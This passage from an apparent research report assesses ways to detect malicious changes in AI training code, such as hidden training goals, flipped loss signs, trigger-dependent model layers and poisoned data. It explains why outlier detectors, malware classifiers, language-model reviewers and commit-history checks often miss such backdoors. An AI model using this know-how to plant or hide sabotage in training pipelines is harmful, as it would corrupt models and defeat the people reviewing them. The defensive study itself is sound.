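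| Loss | A second, hidden training goal, or a changed sign | Either | Many for standard losses, few for custom ones | May flag a hidden goal in a standard loss; probably misses a changed sign |
| Model definition | An extra calculation that depends on a trigger | Usually addition | Many for common layers, few for new designs | Uncertain, with many false alarms on new designs |
| Evaluation | Certain examples left out of the score | Usually alteration | Many for standard measures | May flag a change to a widely copied measure; probably misses it elsewhere |
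| Configuration | A different data source or learning rate | Alteration | None, as settings are not functions | Misses it |

The optimiser has no row because most training scripts import one from a library. An attacker would usually have to tamper with that library to change the optimiser.

Network access is a weaker warning sign in a data loader than in a loss function. Jebnoun and colleagues give an example of two nearly identical functions that read images, one from a file and the other from a web address. A detector with many such pairs in its reference set should treat a download as normal. An unexpected upload might still stand out, but uploads and downloads can share much of their code.

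A change to how the training code selects examples would stand out even less. *Architectural Backdoors in Neural Networks* (Bober-Irizar, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) notes that earlier research had controlled a model's behaviour by manipulating how its training data was sampled. Every training pipeline samples data, so such a change need not add an unfamiliar kind of operation.

**Model definition.** Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor in a network's design can survive retraining from scratch, because retraining changes the parameters but not the malicious calculation built into the model. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025), a survey, therefore treats these backdoors separately from poisoned data and from backdoors in a model's parameters. It adds that software for designing networks automatically can produce very complex structures, which makes malicious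 logic harder to find. Such structures would probably also make an outlier detector less reliable, since an unusual design is often the goal of the research.

A detector's ranking helps only if the reviewer recognises the payload after opening the function. Briglia, Maljkovic and colleagues (2026), in *Architectural Backdoors in Vision-Language Model Supply Chains via Representation Steering*, tested this with 14 machine-learning practitioners, mostly doctoral students. Each received clean and backdoored versions of the files that define the models Qwen3-VL and BLIP. The payload changed about 1 to 1.5% of a file and used ordinary neural-network operations in the style of the surrounding code.

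The participants first spent 15 minutes choosing the version they preferred, without being warned about a possible backdoor. Eight of the 14 chose the backdoored Qwen3-VL and ten chose the backdoored BLIP. Nobody raised a security concern. Briglia and colleagues then told them that a backdoor might be present, described roughly how it would behave and gave them five more minutes. One participant found the backdoor in Qwen3-VL, and nobody found the one in BLIP. Several participants marked harmless parts as suspicious.

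The study is small, and Briglia and colleagues present it as qualitative evidence. Five minutes is very little time for an audit, but the participants already had the right files. A real reviewer would have to find them among thousands.

Ranking functions instead of files could make the reviewer's job easier. A 20-line payload is about 1.3% of a 1,500-line file, so it would hardly change an embedding averaged over the whole file. The same payload is a third of a 60-line function, or all of the code if it forms its own function. The reviewer would also have far less to read, though the function might still look like any other layer, both to the reviewer and in its embedding.

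A small alteration is easiest to find in evaluation code that calculates a standard measure of accuracy. Jebnoun and colleagues found exact copies of a function that measures how well a predicted box overlaps with an object's true position in a picture. There is only one correct way to calculate this overlap, so a version that gives a different answer deserves attention.

LOF would give a very high score to a changed copy of a function whose other copies are identical. The distance between identical copies is zero, so their local density is infinite, and any copy with a different embedding gets an infinite score unless the software sets a limit. Adding a comment would be enough to cause this if the embedder takes comments into account. For exact copies, a plain text comparison that ignores comments and layout would work at least as well as an embedding.

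Most evaluation code is less uniform. A project may have its own rules for choosing test examples or grading answers, and an altered rule would be about as hard to find as one in a custom data filter.

### What code embeddings do not cover

Some attacks on a training pipeline leave every function unchanged. A better embedder would not help detect them, because the detector examines only functions.

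Settings are the simplest case. Training scripts often read the learning rate, the data location and the list of evaluation tests from separate files. If someone changes the data location, the loading function stays the same and so does its score. A reviewer could embed the settings file as text, but paths and numbers in such files normally vary, and whether a new path is malicious depends on the data stored there.

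Build steps cause a similar problem. In the LiteLLM attack, the extra line in the settings file was a valid instruction to the build tool, and the harmful content was in the folder that the tool copied. A detector has to examine the package that users install, since the repository may not contain everything in it. Even examining the package can't show how the extra files got there.

Poisoned data files also leave the training code unchanged, because the pipeline reads them with the same functions it uses for clean files. If the data are themselves code, as in *Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators*, a reviewer could embed them too, but that would be a separate search with its own reference set.

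Pipelines that start from a downloaded model carry a further risk, because some model files store the network's calculations as a graph of connected operations instead of source code. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* reports that a scan of Hugging Face flagged 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. One was in a popular model file whose graph contained parts resembling an architectural backdoor. These issues are not confirmed attacks, but a detector that embeds Python functions would not have examined the graph.

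### No direct test so far

No one appears to have published a test of whether outlier analysis of code embeddings finds malicious changes planted in AI training code. Ghannoum and Ghafari's CodeGarrison probably comes closest, but it relies on labelled examples, and the functions it examined were data for training a model, not part of the code that trains one.

A direct test would need little computing, because the detector doesn't have to run the training code. Researchers could plant each kind of change from the table, one at a time, in existing open-source projects and make harmless edits of the same size for comparison. Confirming that each planted change gives a model a backdoor would take more computing, because it requires training the models. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov have already confirmed this for changes to the loss computation and published their code, so a hidden training goal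 in a loss function would be a practical place to start.

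## What happens when ordinary code changes or AI writes most of it?

A detector that compares functions with last year's code can make mistakes even when nobody attacks, because legitimate code keeps changing. Such a change between building the detector and using it is called distribution shift. When a team moves to a new machine-learning framework, its training loops call different functions and have a different structure. Refactoring, which reorganises code without changing what it does, splits some functions and merges others. New programmers write code differently, and a new research direction adds loss functions and layers that the project never had. All of these functions can lie far from the reference set even though they are harmless.

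Attacks change too, and some researchers count this as distribution shift. *Towards More Trustworthy Deep Code Models by Enabling Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) defines the term broadly, as any change that makes code differ from what a model trained on. New benign code mostly causes false alarms, which are hard for a reviewer to overlook, while new attacks can go undetected.

### One threshold before and after a migration

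As an invented example, suppose that a project has 2,000 benign functions whose outlier scores follow a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The reviewer sets the threshold at 0.416, which 1% of these functions exceed. Tampering raises a function's score by 0.15. The team then moves half of the functions to a new framework, which raises their scores by 0.08.

| | Threshold | False alarms | Recall, functions on the old framework | Recall, functions on the new framework |
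|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the migration | 0.416 | 20 | 75% | – |
| After, same threshold | 0.416 | 244 | 75% | 99% |
| After, higher threshold | 0.483 | 20 | 26% | 83% |

If the threshold stays the same, the detector misses no more attacks than before, but the reviewer has 12 times as many false alarms to read. Raising the threshold brings the false alarms back to 20, but recall on code in the old framework drops to 26%, even though that code has not changed. A separate threshold of 0.496 for the migrated functions would avoid this, restoring 75% recall in both halves with 20 false alarms in total.

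A change in the attacks has a different effect. If tampering raised scores by only 0.08 before the migration, there would still be 20 false alarms, but recall would be 23%.

Too many false alarms can also end a detection programme. PyPI started a malware-scanning trial in 2020 and dropped it two years later for this reason, according to *One Detector Fits All*.

### Drift in network traffic and malware

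Dragoi, Burceanu and colleagues (2022) made an early long-term measurement in *AnoShift*, using ten years of network traffic to 348 honeypots (machines set up to attract attackers) at Kyoto University. They trained detectors on traffic from 2006 to 2010, then tested them on other traffic from the same years and on traffic from two later periods. The table gives the AUROC for five of the detectors, where guessing gives 50%.

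| Detector | 2006–2010 | 2011–2013 | 2014–2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep SVDD | 92.7% | 87.0% | 34.5% |
| LOF | 91.5% | 79.3% | 35.0% |
| Isolation forest | 86.1% | 75.3% | 27.2% |
| ECOD | 84.8% | 44.9% | 49.2% |
| Autoencoder | 81.0% | 44.1% | 20.0% |

By 2014–2015, most of these detectors tended to rate attacks as *more* normal than ordinary traffic. Normal traffic had moved away from the training data, and the later attacks resembled the normal traffic of earlier years. Dragoi and colleagues suggest that one cause was the growth of DNS traffic (lookups of internet addresses) from 4% of the total in 2013 to 37% in 2014. A framework migration could change a code base just as suddenly. But 89.5% of the honeypot traffic was malicious, so these figures are weak evidence of how fast a detector for code would decline.

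There is more recent evidence on malware. Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025), in *LAMDA*, collected about a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, with none from 2015. They trained several classifiers on apps from the first two years. These are the results for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees:

| Test apps from | F1 | Malware missed | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013–2014 | 97.5% | 1.7% | 2.7% |
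| 2016–2017 | 59.5% | 50.5% | 1.9% |
| 2018–2025 | 47.2% | 64.1% | 1.3% |

A team that monitored only false alarms would have thought the detector was improving. F1 recovered somewhat in 2019–2022 before falling again, and on an older collection of apps it fell only from 86.0% to 68.2%. An outlier detector should be more sensitive than LightGBM to changes in benign code, because it learns only what is normal, while LightGBM also learned from labelled malware.

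Malicious packages can become harder to detect by becoming simpler. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* reports that one classifier, SAP, caught 87% of the malicious packages from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023. Over the same period, the average number of calls per malicious package to sensitive operations, such as opening files or network connections, fell from 12.5 to 6.8. The paper calls this "concept convergence" because malicious packages came to look more like benign ones, which would also make them harder to find by outlier analysis.

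Embeddings can also become outdated. Cerebro, a detector based on the language model BERT, caught 77% of malicious packages from 2022 but 27% of those from 2024–2025. The paper attributes the drop to changes in attack code that the embeddings don't capture. The only outlier detector in the paper, EMPHunter, clusters installation scripts. For attacks that used such scripts, EMPHunter ranked the malicious package in its top ten 80% of the time when it was grouped with 111 benign ones. The paper doesn't break down EMPHunter's results by year, so it doesn't show how well outlier analysis works over time.

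Two papers measured drift on source code, both with trained classifiers. In *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025), a vulnerability detector's F1 fell from above 0.8 to below 0.3 on code from later periods. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Code Language Models for Security Patch Detection* (2026), CodeBERT's F1 fell from 0.88 to 0.58 when the test data came from a later period. According to that paper, much of this fall reflects the make-up of the dataset, because later periods contain more unfamiliar projects and fewer vulnerabilities. Testing only on unfamiliar projects, without regard to time, lowered F1 by 16 to 28% for models given only code. A detector could therefore perform worse on a new research project even if the detector was updated just before the project began.

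### Refitting on recent code

The obvious remedy is to refit the detector on recent code. For malware classifiers, this means regularly having experts label new samples and then retraining, which *Trident* (2026) describes as effective but slow and costly. Gao, Sun and colleagues add that detectors built on large pretrained models, including Cerebro, take a lot of time and computing to update. An outlier detector with an off-the-shelf embedder takes much less work to refit. The reviewer embeds the recent functions, adds them to the reference set and chooses a new threshold, without needing labels. But this does not help if the embedder is outdated and gives nearly the same vector to very different functions in a new framework.

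Refitting the detector once is unlikely to work for long. *DRIFT* (2026) tested detectors of the web addresses that malware generates automatically, and found that those trained on data from 2023 started with low error rates but got much worse within one or two years. Dragoi and colleagues compared several ways of updating a detector with each new year of traffic. The best was to train a new model on the year's data while keeping its predictions close to those of the previous model, but this raised AUROC by only about 3% on average.

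The main danger of refitting is that malicious code already merged may contaminate the reference set. If that set consists of earlier versions of each function, a tampered version becomes the standard for judging the next one, so later edits that keep the payload look normal.

A migration makes this mistake more likely. In the invented example, a payload merged during the migration would be one of about 245 flagged functions. If the reviewer assumed that the new framework had caused all the alarms and refitted without reading the functions, the payload would enter the reference set with the rest. At five minutes per function, reading all 245 first would take about 20 hours.

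Waiting before adding new code to the reference set gives people more time to discover an attack, but older code can still be malicious. The Discord token thief that Tsfaty and Fire used went unnoticed for seven months, so a six-month delay would not have kept it out. *Today's Cat Is Tomorrow's Dog* (2025) makes a similar point about vulnerability detectors, whose evaluations often ignore when each vulnerability became known. Code that seemed clean at a refit may later turn out to be malicious. A reviewer could instead keep the last trusted reference set and score new functions against it, accepting more false alarms.

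### Is AI-written code more uniform?

AI now writes much of the benign code at some companies. Anthropic's AI model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to a securities filing that Infobae reported on in October 2026. If AI-written functions vary less than human-written ones, malicious functions should be easier to detect.

The most relevant evidence comes from machine-learning competitions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture* (Burtch, 2026) analysed 61,565 public submissions to the competition site Kaggle from 2019 to mid-2026. It measured how much submissions to the same competition differed, both by the words and symbols in the code and by embeddings from voyage-code-3, a code-search model. The table shows how the monthly trend changed after ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

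| Measure | Expected distance at ChatGPT's release | Change in monthly trend | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words and symbols | 0.777 | −0.0017 | −0.0029 to −0.0005 |
| Embeddings | 0.556 | −0.0007 | −0.0021 to 0.0006 |

The first trend adds up to a fall of about 0.07, or 9%, over 43 months. Burtch concludes that AI has made the wording of code more uniform but not the approach behind it. The embedding result doesn't fully support this conclusion, because its confidence interval includes a fall as large as the one in wording. Competitions with more AI-written code also had slightly closer embeddings. But the number of independent directions in which submissions varied fell for wording and did not change significantly for embeddings, which supports Burtch's view.

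The details are less encouraging for outlier detection. Variable names and code for loading and plotting data became more alike, but calls to machine-learning algorithms did not. The most unusual submissions remained about as unusual as before, and unusual benign code causes false alarms. Uniformity can even make a harmless choice stand out. By May 2026, 92% of the submissions that set a random seed (an arbitrary number that makes a run repeatable) used 42 at least once, so a program that set a seed but never used 42 was an exception.

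*What is the Difference Between Me and You?* (Improta, Liguori and Cotroneo, 2026) compared 787,562 human-written functions in Python, Java and C with versions that AI models wrote from descriptions of those functions. In Python, the human functions averaged 12.8 lines with a standard deviation of 15.4, while the AI versions averaged 6.6 lines with a standard deviation of 5.1. The AI versions therefore varied less in length, even relative to their shorter average. The AI versions also used only 88% as many distinct words and symbols, but this is weak evidence of uniformity because shorter texts usually contain fewer distinct words.

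Most of the models were old, including GPT-3.5 Turbo, and they did not see the rest of the project. The missing context probably matters, because *code_transformed* (2025) found that models imitate human style closely when given a human solution to work from. An AI agent that reads a project before adding to it may therefore write code more like the existing functions.

In real projects, however, *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) found more duplication in human-written code than in AI-written code, mainly because people repeated code across files. About 28% of the human-written lines were duplicates. If AI replaces this copied code, a project could contain fewer near-identical functions for a detector to use as a reference.

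Newer models may write more uniform code than those in Improta and colleagues' study. Wang and colleagues found that as Qwen2.5 models got larger, they wrote more correct programs, but the novelty of their programs declined or levelled off. However, the study measured novelty by how much a model's programs differed from earlier solutions, not from one another.

### Would malicious code stand out against AI-written code?

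One prediction is that foreign code will be easier to detect when benign code is more uniform. If the spread of benign embeddings fell by the same 9% as Burtch's wording measure, a payload that shifted a function's embedding by the same distance as before would produce a shift about 10% larger relative to that spread. This would help little with payloads that barely move the embedding.

The opposite prediction is that an attacker can have the model that wrote the benign code write the payload too, so both will share a style. Improta and colleagues trained a simple statistical model on each author's code, counting each AI model as an author, and tested how well it predicted everyone else's. The AI models' code formed a group separate from human code, which supports the idea of a shared style. *UCSC-NLP at SemEval-2026 Task 13* (2026) suggests that code from different models looks alike because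 the models have similar designs and learn from much of the same code.

Both predictions could be right for different attacks. In an AI-written project, a human-written payload should stand out more and an AI-written one should stand out less. In the OpenSSH case study, the detector found a malicious function that ChatGPT had rewritten, but people had written most of the surrounding code. The same function might be harder to find in a project that ChatGPT had written.

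The evidence for a shared AI style is better than the evidence for a more uniform background in embedding space, but neither prediction about detection seems to have been tested. Embeddings also capture more than style. Code that searches for passwords would still be out of place in a loss function, whichever model wrote it. So AI authorship should matter most for detectors that rely on recognising an outside author, and for payloads that use the same operations as the code around them.

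### When a team changes its coding model

The distribution of a project's code can shift suddenly when the project switches from one AI model to another. In Improta and colleagues' tests on C, functions by DeepSeek-Coder averaged 7.1 lines and those by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B averaged 14.5. A team that switched from the first to the second could see its new functions double in length, even if the project's goals stayed the same. Such differences may affect detectors. *Whitespaces Don't Lie* (2026) notes that tools trained to recognise one model family's prose may fail on another's.

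The reviewer would then have to refit the detector, but would have little trusted code written by the new model. The reviewer could ask the new model to rewrite functions that people have already checked, then test that the rewrites behave the same and add them to the reference set. That would let the detector learn the new style before the team merges any of the new model's code. Someone would still need to review the rewrites, because the new model could insert something malicious.

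## What else can be checked without running the code?

Besides computing outlier scores, a reviewer can use a supervised detector to compare a package with known malware, or use a language model to assess the code's purpose. A reviewer can also examine who changed the code and when, or compare a released package with its public source. Most of the evidence on these methods concerns code that steals data or gives an attacker access, so claims about how well they detect tampered training logic are largely predictions.

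### Detectors trained on known malware

A supervised detector learns from packages that people have labelled as malicious or benign. The detector in *One Detector Fits All* describes each package with several hundred numbers, including counts of 215 sensitive operations such as opening network connections, reading files and running commands. It also checks for suspicious sequences of these operations and for encoded text. A model made of many decision trees then computes a score from these numbers.

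The researchers tested it on 91,949 packages from 37 days of PyPI uploads, including 216 known malicious ones. The results depended on the highest false positive rate the researchers allowed.

| Limit on false positive rate | Malicious packages found | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | 2.1% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 18.7% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 53.2% |
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 68.8% |

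With the 0.1% limit, the detector found about 2.5 malicious packages a day and raised about two false alarms. At about a minute per alert, checking all 173 alerts would take about 33 minutes a week, and PyPI's maintainers have roughly 20. The paper concludes that the detector fits within that time because it counts only the false alarms, which take 15 minutes a week, but a reviewer can't tell in advance which alerts are false. The 0.05% limit would require 21 minutes a week but finds only 36% of the malicious packages. Even 36% may be too high, because malicious packages that nobody has discovered are counted as benign.

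With a 1% limit, a version of the detector found about 95% of the malicious packages in a standard benchmark collection but only 69% of those in a live stream of uploads. Adding recent uploads to the training data raised recall on a later stream from 71% to 83%.

*Cutting the Gordian Knot* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing tools for detecting malicious PyPI packages have false positive rates of 15 to 30%. In the team's own tests, ten existing detectors wrongly flagged between 139 and 2,117 of 2,394 benign packages, a much wider range of roughly 6 to 88%. Guo and colleagues chose popular packages because these cause more false alarms, which may explain some of the highest rates.

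Guo and colleagues' own detector, PyGuard, learns from such mistakes. They ran four scanners on 18,137 packages and collected the code that the scanners flagged, rightly or wrongly. The language model GPT-4.1 translated each piece into a sequence of actions, such as reading a file and then sending data. From these sequences, they extracted 304 patterns that help separate malicious from benign code. If new code matches none of the clear-cut patterns, a language model compares it with similar known examples and decides whether it is malicious.

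On 4,757 test packages, about half of them malicious, PyGuard flagged 2 benign packages (a false positive rate of 0.08%) and missed 19 malicious ones. On 2,098 newer packages, it flagged 5 benign ones (0.5%) and missed 49 malicious ones. At these rates, it would raise about 77 or 460 false alarms on the 37-day stream of PyPI uploads, so its advantage over the decision-tree detector depends on which test better resembles real uploads. PyGuard found 219 previously unlisted malicious packages among 8,249 new ones in 2024, and PyPI's maintainers confirmed and removed all of them.

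Both detectors learn from known malware, but tampering with a training objective may not resemble it. PyGuard only analyses files that contain a sensitive operation. A file of loss functions normally contains none, so PyGuard would probably skip it. Flipping the sign of a loss would not change any of the 215 counts that the decision-tree detector uses.

A supervised detector could learn from planted examples of tampered training code, but the accuracy of Ghannoum and Ghafari's CodeGarrison fell to 61% on one unfamiliar attack tool. Outlier analysis at least gives every function a score. Supervised detectors seem better for detecting credential theft, because researchers have tested them on live uploads and counted both hits and false alarms.

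### Language models that read the code

A language model can also review code without a list of known patterns. If it judges each function separately, copies of a payload can't make one another look normal. It can also compare a function with its documentation and flag a loss function that does more than documented, which an outlier score cannot do.

Guo and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 without PyGuard's patterns. It flagged 115 benign packages and missed 34 malicious ones in the main test, and missed 233 malicious ones in the newer test. Guo and colleagues then scrambled the names, text and structure of code in benign and malicious packages. GPT-4.1 flagged 637 of the 1,019 scrambled benign packages, perhaps because it treated scrambling as a sign of malice. With PyGuard's patterns, it flagged 25 of them.

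GPT-4.1 is an old model, and current models would probably be better at recognising stolen passwords. Tampering in research code is harder to detect. On a 2026 benchmark of nine machine-learning research code bases, neither frontier models nor people assisted by them reliably found the planted flaws.

Suspect code can also contain text meant to influence the model reading it. Guo and colleagues reduce this risk by giving the model relevant extracts instead of whole files, but the model may then miss a change whose meaning depends on the rest of the pipeline.

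### Evidence from a project's history

*Detecting Backdoors in Collaboration Graphs of Software Repositories* (Ganz, Ashraf and colleagues, 2023) looks for unusual changes instead of unusual code. In 2021, for example, attackers added a backdoor to the programming language PHP under a maintainer's name. They described the change as a typo fix and made it at about 6 a.m., although the maintainer's previous 20 commits to the main branch had all come after 6 p.m.

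A collaboration graph links each commit to its developer and to the files and functions it changed. It also records details such as the commit's time and message and the developer's past activity. A neural network turns each item and its links into a vector, and the detector scores the vector by its distance from the centre of normal vectors. This is also outlier analysis, but the vectors describe how people changed the code rather than the code itself.

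Ganz and colleagues trained the detector on 90 GitHub projects, to which they added artificial anomalies such as commits with a false author or time. They tested it on 19 other projects with real backdoors, and it found 15 of them.

That result is less impressive than it looks, because 11 of the 19 were small projects with the same malware, and the detector caught every one. Six of these had only one commit, so there was no benign commit to flag by mistake. The detector found the backdoor in only four of the eight larger projects. Two of the four it missed came from the projects' own maintainers, whose involvement did not look suspicious.

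Ganz and colleagues report a false positive rate of 0.70% across all commits, or 10.75% when every project counts equally. The 0.70% figure doesn't match their results for individual projects, which add up to about 156 false alarms in 6,656 commits, or 2.3%.

They also work out when such a detector is worth using. Suppose that reviewing a commit costs r and missing a backdoor costs d. Using the detector is cheaper than reviewing everything and cheaper than reviewing nothing if

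FN / (FN + TN) < r/d < TP / (TP + FP)

Here the detector flags TP malicious and FP benign commits, and does not flag FN malicious and TN benign commits. By Ganz and colleagues' counts, r/d must lie between 0.06% and 24%. Their example has a review cost of $50 and a loss of $1,400, for a ratio of 3.6%.

A backdoor in an AI model could cost far more. If the loss were $1 million, the ratio would be 0.005%, and reviewing every commit would be cheaper than relying on the detector. But the formula assumes that a reviewer always recognises a backdoor, and only one of the 14 practitioners in Briglia and colleagues' experiment found either of the two backdoors they examined.

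This method is attractive for training code mainly because the payload's size matters little. A commit that changes a single symbol in a loss function can still be very unusual. However, if AI agents make most of a project's commits through shared accounts, working hours and personal habits will probably be less informative. A team might also have to rebuild the detector, since Kokkonis and colleagues could not get the published version to run on a modern system.

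### Comparing a package with its source

*LastPyMile* (Vu, Massacci and colleagues, 2021) compares released packages with their public repositories. Its tool, also called LastPyMile, lists the files and lines in a package that did not appear at any point in the repository's history. This kind of comparison should have exposed at least the large file that held the stealer in LiteLLM 1.107.0, because that file was in the released package but not in the public repository.

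A difference between a package's released archive and its repository is, alone, weak evidence of an attack. Vu and colleagues compared 93,252 archives from 2,438 popular PyPI packages with their repositories and found that 65% of the archives differed in some way. Build tools cause many of these differences by adding details such as version numbers. Only 5.8% of the archives had differences in Python files.

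The comparison is more useful as a filter for another scanner. The scanner Bandit, with extra rules for malicious code, raised 1,044 alerts on one malicious package and 505 to 1,398 on each of three benign ones. When Bandit scanned only the lines missing from the repository, it raised 12 alerts on the malicious package and none on the benign ones. Vu and colleagues report that the filter also kept the alerts on malicious code in every other known malicious package they tried, but they give detailed counts for only six packages.

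This method assumes that the repository is clean. If someone has merged a tampered loss function into it, the package and the repository match. LastPyMile also reports added lines but not deleted ones, so it would not flag a check removed from a data filter. Its line-by-line scan covers only `.py` files, so it might have skipped LiteLLM's start-up files.

### What running the code adds

Kokkonis and colleagues' tool Lily, by contrast, runs the code. Its detection rate was 90% and its false alarm rate was 0.2%, averaged over 20 ten-minute runs on each of 13 backdoored and 432 safe commits. Results differ between runs because the machine-generated inputs vary. Lily flagged the hardest backdoor to detect in 13 of 20 runs. If runs are independent, at least one of three runs would flag it about 96% of the time.

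Running code shows what it does, regardless of how it is written. An embedding of an encoded string reveals little about the string's contents, but when the program decodes and runs the string, Lily can observe the resulting system calls. Lily also identifies the lines responsible. In the tampered release of vsFTPd, it narrowed 1,407 lines of differences to seven, whereas an outlier ranking gives the reviewer a whole function to read.

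But a test run reveals only the behavior that its inputs trigger. Across 337 commits that changed code, Lily's inputs reached about 32% of the lines on average, while a static method can read every line. Lily also monitors only system calls, so a better test for training code would run the old and new versions of a loss function on the same inputs and compare the results. If the new version had a flipped sign, it would return −2.3 where the old one returned 2.3. Kokkonis and colleagues describe earlier methods that compare versions of ordinary software in this way. The reviewer would still have to decide whether a difference was intentional.

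The table compares the resources each check requires. The last column gives a prediction for a small loss-function change already merged into the repository.

| Check | Cost in published tests | What it needs | Small change to a loss function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier scores (MSDT) | 10 minutes for 48,627 functions | Comparable benign functions | Probably misses it |
| Decision-tree detector | Under a second per package | Thousands of labelled packages | Misses it |
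| PyGuard | 34 seconds and 2.3 cents per package | Labelled packages and a language model | Probably skips the file |
| Language models alone (SocketAI) | 165 seconds and 15.6 cents per package | A capable model | Uncertain |
| Project history | Not reported | A detailed version history | Flags it only if the commit is unusual |
| LastPyMile | 34 to 145 seconds for each of four packages | A clean repository | Misses it |
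| Lily | 10 minutes per run on four processor cores | An older version and a way to feed in inputs | Probably misses it |

### Ordering a review queue

An outlier ranking can be useful even if it misses many payloads, because it can set the order in which functions go to a reviewer or a slower check. For example, if a code base has 20,000 functions, 2 of them malicious, a reviewer with 10 hours who spends five minutes on each function can read 120. If those 120 were chosen at random, the reviewer would find 0.012 malicious functions on average.

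Suppose the reviewer flags the functions with the highest outlier scores, which include 60% of malicious functions and 2% of benign ones. A check of the project's history flags 50% of malicious functions and 3% of benign ones. These rates are invented, and the table assumes that the two checks' errors are independent.

| Flagged by | Malicious functions expected | Benign functions | Hours to read all |
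|---|---|---|---|
| Both checks | 0.6 | 12 | 1 |
| Outlier score only | 0.6 | 388 | 32 |
| History only | 0.4 | 588 | 49 |
| Neither | 0.4 | 19,010 | 1,584 |

With the outlier flags alone, 10 hours of reading in random order would find 0.36 malicious functions on average. If the reviewer starts with the functions that both checks flagged, the first hour finds 0.6, and nine more hours on the other outliers add about 0.17. The total of 0.77 is more than twice as high for the same 10 hours. Sorting each group by outlier score could improve it. These figures assume that the reviewer recognises every payload on reading it.

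The history check helps only if it changes the odds that a function is malicious after the reviewer already knows its outlier flag. If O stands for the outlier flag and H for the history flag, the odds for a function with both are

prior odds × [P(O | malicious) / P(O | benign)] × [P(H | O, malicious) / P(H | O, benign)]

In the example, the prior odds are 2 to 19,998. The outlier flag multiplies them by 0.6/0.02, or 30, and the history flag by 0.5/0.03, or about 17, which gives odds of about 1 to 20. But suppose half of the benign outliers also came from unusual commits, perhaps because new contributors wrote most of the project's experiments. The history factor would then be 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the history flag would add nothing for a function with a high outlier score.

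Lily raises an alarm only when an input causes behaviour that is both new and unusual. Kokkonis and colleagues measured how much this combination reduces false alarms. On safe commits, a version that checked only for unusual behaviour raised false alarms in 14% of runs, and one that checked only for new behaviour did so in 10%. Requiring both reduced the rate to 0.2%. If the two versions' false alarms were independent, the combined rate would be about 1.4%. The actual rate is lower at least partly because the same input has to meet both conditions. Kokkonis and colleagues did not report how many backdoors each version would catch, so it is unclear how much requiring both reduces recall.

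For training code, an outlier score is probably best combined with a check that uses different evidence. Reuben and colleagues' name-prediction score also depends on the function's body, so both scores could flag an unusual but legitimate loss function. Checking the commit history or comparing packages is more likely to produce different errors.

### A fair test on training code

A direct test on training code should start with malicious changes that are realistically rare. Researchers could plant one change in each of several copies of a real project and leave many other copies untouched. In a project with 2,000 functions, one planted change gives a contamination rate of 0.05%. Planting one at a time also prevents payloads from masking one another. A separate test could measure masking by planting the same payload several times in one copy.

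Researchers should tune and test a detector on different kinds of change. Ganz and colleagues, for example, calibrated their detector on artificial anomalies and tested it on real backdoors. Researchers could similarly tune a detector on code that sends data elsewhere, then test it on changed data filters and hidden training goals. They should also test it on unfamiliar projects and later code, given how far recall fell between the benchmark and the live PyPI uploads.

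The benign code should include custom losses, new model designs, abandoned experiments and moves between frameworks, because these are likely to cause most of the false alarms. It should also include, for every planted change, a harmless edit of similar size in a similar function. Edits by the projects' own developers would be better than artificial ones, which may all share a style.

Every method, including simple ones such as reading the most recently changed functions first, should get the same review time, such as 10 hours per project. Time spent on any alert, correct or not, should count towards that limit. The main result would be the share of planted changes that reviewers find within it. If an outlier ranking doesn't beat the simple methods, its extra complexity is hard to justify.

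Human reviewers should read the flagged functions without knowing whether a project contains a planted change. Researchers could then separate payloads that were ranked too low to be reviewed from those that a reviewer read but did not recognise. They would also need enough planted changes of each kind to estimate the detection rate precisely. If reviewers found 10 out of 20, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 27% to 73%. With 50 out of 100, it would run from about 40% to 60%.
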